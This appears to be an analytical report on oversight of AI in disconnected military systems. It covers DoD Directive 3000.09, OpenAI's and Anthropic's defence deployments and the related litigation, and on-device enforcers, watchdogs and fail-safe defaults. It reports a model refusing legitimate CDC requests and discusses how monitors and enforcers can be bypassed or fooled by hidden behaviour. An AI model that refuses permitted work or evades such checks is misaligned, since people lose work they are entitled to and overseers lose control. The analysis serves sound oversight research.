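The army also has to decide what to do when a monitoring system flags a drone in flight. Cutting the drone off from the network or ordering it home could leave a patrol without warning of an ambush, but ignoring the alarm could let an enemy-controlled drone send the patrol false reports.

Suppose one of the 500 drones is compromised, and a check catches 90% of compromised drones but wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. These rates are purely illustrative. On average, the check will flag five healthy drones and 0.9 compromised ones, so a flagged drone has only about a 15% chance of being compromised. Quarantining every flagged drone makes sense only if

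harm from missing a compromised drone > 5.5 × harm from quarantining a healthy one

At the launch site, this condition is easy to meet because the crew can use another drone. During a mission, whether it is met depends on what the drone can do. If the drone can hand out keys or direct other machines, the army should probably cut it off at once. If it only sends video, the army may do better to restrict it like any unverified drone and inspect it after it lands.

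A second check would make the decision easier. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, a drone that fails both has a 94% chance of being compromised. But requiring two failures would raise the share of compromised drones that go undetected from 10% to 19%. The checks may also share a cause of error, such as a damaged sensor or an outdated list of approved software, which would make a second failure weaker evidence of compromise.

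An outdated list could make all 500 drones fail together. To avoid grounding the fleet, an automatic system should stop after a set number of quarantines, perhaps ten in an hour, and alert an operator.

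## Human and vendor oversight of disconnected systems

An alert about a suspect drone is useful only if someone can still communicate with the drone. Three groups oversee edge AI, and losing the link affects each differently. Operators can intervene, for example by calling off a strike. Commanders and agencies can review what a system did and change its orders or withdraw it. The company that made the model can monitor how customers use it and block uses it forbids.

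| Kind of oversight | With a working link | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's power to intervene | The operator can stop or redirect the device | Ends, unless someone is close enough to use a local stop control |
| Commander's and agency's review | Reports arrive during the mission | Continues, but only once the device or its log comes back |
| Maker's monitoring | The maker sees requests that pass through servers it runs | Ends |

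### What Directive 3000.09 requires

DoD's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last reissued on 25 January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon that an operator can override still counts as autonomous if it doesn't need the operator's approval for each target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

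The directive requires designers to let the people who command and operate an autonomous weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve every shot. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the mission, so a commander might exercise that judgment hours before a strike by choosing the area and the type of target.

Other requirements affect a disconnected weapon more directly. Testing has to show that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A jammed drone can't get that input, so it has to break off. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy defence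 secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

The 2023 edition appears to still be in force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was still calling for an update to its definitions in July. Congress may add its own rules. Senator Mark Kelly put a provision in the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but that approval doesn't bind DoD.

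### OpenAI's cloud-only argument

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for DoD's classified systems and promised that they would not direct autonomous weapons. The company explained why in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Its central argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A fully autonomous weapon needs a model deployed at the edge.
2. The agreement lets OpenAI's models run only in the cloud.
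3. OpenAI's models therefore cannot power fully autonomous weapons.

Fully autonomous weapons do not always need edge deployment. A drone needs an onboard model if it must keep choosing targets after an enemy jams it. But the directive's definition depends on whether a person has to act, not on where the computer is. A circling drone could send pictures to a cloud model, receive the position of a parked vehicle and let a small onboard tracker guide it over the last kilometre. If nobody has to approve the target, the weapon is fully autonomous and the cloud model has made the decision to attack. A half-second delay would hardly matter for that decision, though it would be too long for dodging trees. GovAI expects some of the first sophisticated drone autonomy to rely on computers off the aircraft.

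A cloud model could also help build the model that runs on board. It could write targeting software or label thousands of training images for another company's drone without any OpenAI weights leaving the cloud. OpenAI's promise not to "direct" weapons might not cover this work. GovAI recommends that AI companies give vetted defence firms access to their best coding tools with fewer guardrails, because it considers such help valuable.

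OpenAI describes the deployment under the agreement as cloud-only, but this is hard to check because the contract passages it has published don't include the restriction or define "cloud". The definition matters because Amazon and special operations planners already want cloud nodes close to the troops, and a node in a truck would offer much less assurance than a guarded data centre.

The published wording on weapons is also narrow and may rule out very little. It bars DoD from using the models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or DoD policy requires human control. But DoD Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement, which commanders can exercise without controlling each attack. OpenAI says the contract ties DoD to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. That would protect against a weaker directive in future, but the current one already gives commanders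 this flexibility.

OpenAI responds that it has safeguards beyond the cloud restriction. It runs its own safety stack (the filters and checks around a model) and can update the classifiers that screen for forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, its safety researchers are also involved, and the company can end the contract if DoD breaks it.

These safeguards work fairly well against the drone that gets its targets from the cloud, because whoever runs the servers should notice a steady stream of aerial pictures, each answered with coordinates. They work less well when someone uses OpenAI's models to help build an onboard model, because code that recognises trucks looks much the same whether it is for a weapon or a traffic camera. OpenAI also can't follow the code once it leaves the cloud. The argument therefore supports only a more modest conclusion,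 that OpenAI's models won't run on board a weapon under this agreement and that the company has a reasonable chance of noticing if someone uses them to direct one.

#### Have the terms changed?

On 2 March 2026, OpenAI announced additional terms that prohibit deliberate surveillance of people in the United States. DoD affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service. The announcement did not change the cloud-only restriction.

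Later terms are less clear. In September, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described a contract document that DoD had released after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The document included a clause requesting a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said it had rejected the clause and that the signed contract didn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later while DoD investigated. The document is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't use it to establish where the models may run.

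A clause on refusals would matter a great deal at the edge. Training a model to refuse certain requests is one of the few safeguards a maker can build into the weights, so it keeps working without a link. But anyone who holds the weights can remove much of this safeguard by fine-tuning, and refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem, but a disconnected unit would have to wait for a new model.

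### Anthropic's models on isolated networks

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for DoD prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the company told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that, according to the filing, the company cannot see or control its models and has no "kill switch" for them once DoD deploys them. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) also reports that Anthropic loses access at that point.

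A second court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, accepted this account as undisputed. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that once Anthropic delivers a model, it cannot see DoD's prompts, change the model, or shut it down. The government version includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The limits on use are purely contractual.

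Anthropic supplied these models through partners' platforms, including those of cloud providers, so its oversight did not end because the models were far from a data centre. A maker may be as unable to monitor a model on an isolated network in a guarded building as one on a drone out of radio range. OpenAI's agreement suggests that a maker can address this on an isolated network by placing its own safeguards and cleared staff inside it, but it can't send an engineer with every drone.

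#### The Pentagon's position

DoD wants its AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" and objects to a company having a veto over military operations. In a memo of 2 March 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected DoD to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the company's limits, which a unit without a link could not do.

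Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already assured DoD that the company did not object to that use. Amodei had also told DoD that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare and had offered to help DoD move to another supplier.

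In court, the government backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The narrower concern that remained was that Anthropic decides how the next version behaves, even though it can't change the copy on DoD's servers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court answered the point about a kill switch by saying that DoD can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

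That concern is reasonable, but it applies to every outside supplier. DoD and the cloud providers test each new version of Claude before using it, although these tests can miss deliberately hidden behaviour. DoD also accepted an agreement that leaves OpenAI in full control of its safety stack. The important difference was that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, agreed to "all lawful purposes".

#### The litigation so far

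Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026. DoD relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| Court | Law | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in California | An older law on defence procurement, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | 27 August: set the label aside as unlawful, partly because DoD had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism |
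| Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | A broader 2018 law on supply chain security | 25 September: upheld the exclusion by two votes to one |

The appeals court's majority held that the 2018 law covers a company that might manipulate a product to deny some of its functions, even if the company has good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to cover deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

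DoD can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

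### If American companies refuse edge deployment

GovAI warns that caution by American companies could leave the US military with worse choices. Drone developers can't fine-tune the leading American models on military data because the companies keep the weights private. Safeguards also hinder developers who use these models to write code for military autonomy. Open-weight models avoid both problems, but the best ones are Chinese, so the military might have to choose between a Chinese model, with its supply risks, and a weaker American one. GovAI recommends that companies consider developing models that the military could buy and run on small hardware.

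The first argument against supplying such models is that a company that puts its weights on thousands of drones has to assume an enemy will eventually capture a copy. The company would also be unable to see how people use the model. It could issue a licence that expires unless renewed, but DoD is unlikely to buy drones that a company could ground in a contract dispute, and a captor who extracted the weights could run them without the licence check.

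Reliability is another reason to hold back. The problems GovAI itself found in large general-purpose models support Amodei's doubts, so a company that refuses today deprives the military of less than the argument suggests. The loss would grow once most drones can run models as capable as today's best.

If one company refuses, the military may also still have other American suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that DoD had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns. But he was talking about limits on use, and a vendor that accepts every lawful use might still refuse to put its weights on a drone.

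GovAI's argument is strongest for small, purpose-built models. An enemy that captured a model trained only to recognise vehicles would learn much less about the maker's most advanced work than one that captured a compressed copy of a leading general model. But using small models doesn't address the concerns of people who oppose any speeding up of autonomous weapons. GovAI accepts that some safety concerns about this are valid and asks companies to weigh them against the risks of refusing.

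### Limits built into the device

When neither the operator nor the maker can reach a drone, the controls have to be on board. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, a January 2026 design proposal for disconnected sensors, proposes that representatives of the command, its lawyers and its safety staff each sign a package before a mission, setting out what the device may do. The device can then check the signatures without a network.

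A separate component, which the proposal calls an enforcer, checks every action and blocks any that break the package's limits, regardless of the model's reasoning. It could run on its own small processor, inside TrustZone or in a separate virtual machine. If the model's computer is wired directly to the weapon's firing circuit, malware on that computer can bypass the enforcer.

Limits are much easier to enforce when the enforcer can check them without relying on the model, as it can with the time, the drone's position and the number of attacks so far. It can't independently check a rule that allows attacks only on tanks if the model identifies the tanks. If a deceptive pattern makes the model label a bus as a tank, the enforcer will allow the attack. A cap of one attack per mission would at least limit the damage.

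Even an area limit depends on how well the drone knows its position. If the drone could be wrong by *e* metres and the permitted zone has a radius of *R* metres, the enforcer should allow an attack only when the estimated position of the target is within

*R* − *e*

metres of the centre. Suppose the zone has a radius of two kilometres and a jammed drone navigates with the inertial sensors described earlier, whose error reaches 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. After one minute, the drone can still use almost the whole zone. After ten minutes it can attack only within 200 metres of the centre, and before the eleventh minute is over it can't attack at all. Errors in measuring the target's distance from the drone would shrink the area further. A drone that ignored its own uncertainty could obey the limit according to its computer and still hit something outside the zone.

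#### Watchdogs and reduced autonomy

The proposal also includes a watchdog that compares the device's behaviour with a record of what is normal. If a drone that usually reports two tanks an hour suddenly reports 200, the watchdog can reduce the drone's autonomy. This idea comes from the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, in which a simple, well-tested controller takes over when a complex one seems about to do something unsafe. The simple controller might only be able to keep a drone level and fly it home, but engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a neural network.

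The proposal ranks autonomy up to Level 5 and limits disconnected devices to Level 3. Ground sensors are limited to Level 2 and may only detect and report. The drones in its example swarm may navigate and classify objects on their own but may not attack without a person. A device also loses permissions the longer it goes without a successful check, on the schedule described earlier.

The proposal estimates that these checks would take about 15 milliseconds in total on a small processor, with a range of 8 to 25. This estimate was projected from other workloads, not measured. At 30 images a second, a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds, so the checks could take from a quarter to three quarters of the time between images. At the upper end of that range, they could slow the model if both share a processor.

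A signed package can support the human judgement that Directive 3000.09 requires, but it records a judgement made before launch. The proposal acknowledges that turning rules of engagement into machine-readable limits takes legal and operational judgement, and that the limits may not fully capture the commander's intent. If officers approve a zone at 6 a.m. because it contains no civilians, and a column of refugees enters it at 10 a.m., the signatures are still valid and the drone has no way to determine that the reason for the approval no longer holds. A package that expires after an hour reduces this risk but shortens missions.

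#### Logs for the people who review

A commander who reviews an attack needs to know what the drone's sensors captured, what the model output, which limits applied and whether anyone overrode them. Under the proposal, the device would record every decision, watchdog alert and override in a hash-linked log like the one described earlier. After reconnecting, the device would have to upload its log and pass a check of its model before it regained full permissions.

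At 30 images a second, a 100-byte log entry for each image takes about 11 megabytes an hour, while saving the images themselves at 100 kilobytes each would take about 11 gigabytes. To limit storage, the drone could keep full images only around alerts and possible attacks. It could also encrypt each entry with a public key whose matching private key stays at headquarters, so that neither the drone nor anyone who captured it could read the encrypted entries.

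A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own log. It could transmit a short record just before impact, but a jammer near the target might block the transmission. Reviewers may then have only the signed package and any footage from another drone, which is very little evidence for judging a mistaken attack.

### When stopping is the more dangerous default

Designers also have to decide in advance what a device does when it loses contact. A drone might circle and wait, fly home, land or carry on with its mission. The proposal's Safe Mode, which a failed clock can trigger, ends all autonomous operation, switches to manual control if any is available and waits for recovery. That suits a sensor on the ground, but a drone in flight with no link has no manual control, so it needs some autonomy to land.

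Stopping is even more dangerous for some defensive weapons. Suppose an automatic gun protects a base from attack drones, and an operator in a bunker approves each shot over a radio link. If the gun stops firing when the link fails, an enemy who learns this will jam the link before every attack.

To compare the two defaults, suppose the link fails 52 times a year, 50 times from ordinary faults and twice because an enemy is jamming it to cover an attack by ten drones. The gun can shoot down 80% of attacking drones without help. During any outage, it also has a one-in-1,000 chance of mistaking a friendly aircraft for a drone and shooting it down. These figures are invented for the example.

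| Default when the link fails | Enemy drones that get through in a year | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Stop firing | 20 | None |
| Keep firing | 4 | About one every 19 years |

Stopping the gun lets 16 more drones through each year. On these figures, it should keep firing unless losing one friendly aircraft is worse than about 300 drone strikes on the base. But if the gun had a one in 20 chance of error in each outage, it would shoot down two or three friendly aircraft a year, and most commanders would prefer it to stop.

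When the link fails, the base could also take a middle course and let the gun fire only at small, low objects that are within a kilometre and heading for the base. The commander could route friendly aircraft around that area in advance. A buried cable to the bunker would help most, because a radio jammer can't disrupt it and the operator would stay in control.

Directive 3000.09 exempts certain operator-supervised weapons from senior review when they defend occupied bases against sudden or mass attacks. Supervision means that an operator can end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. A gun that keeps firing after its only link to the operator fails no longer meets that description, so the exemption may not cover it. Posting a trained soldier beside the gun with a stop switch would restore supervision without a link.
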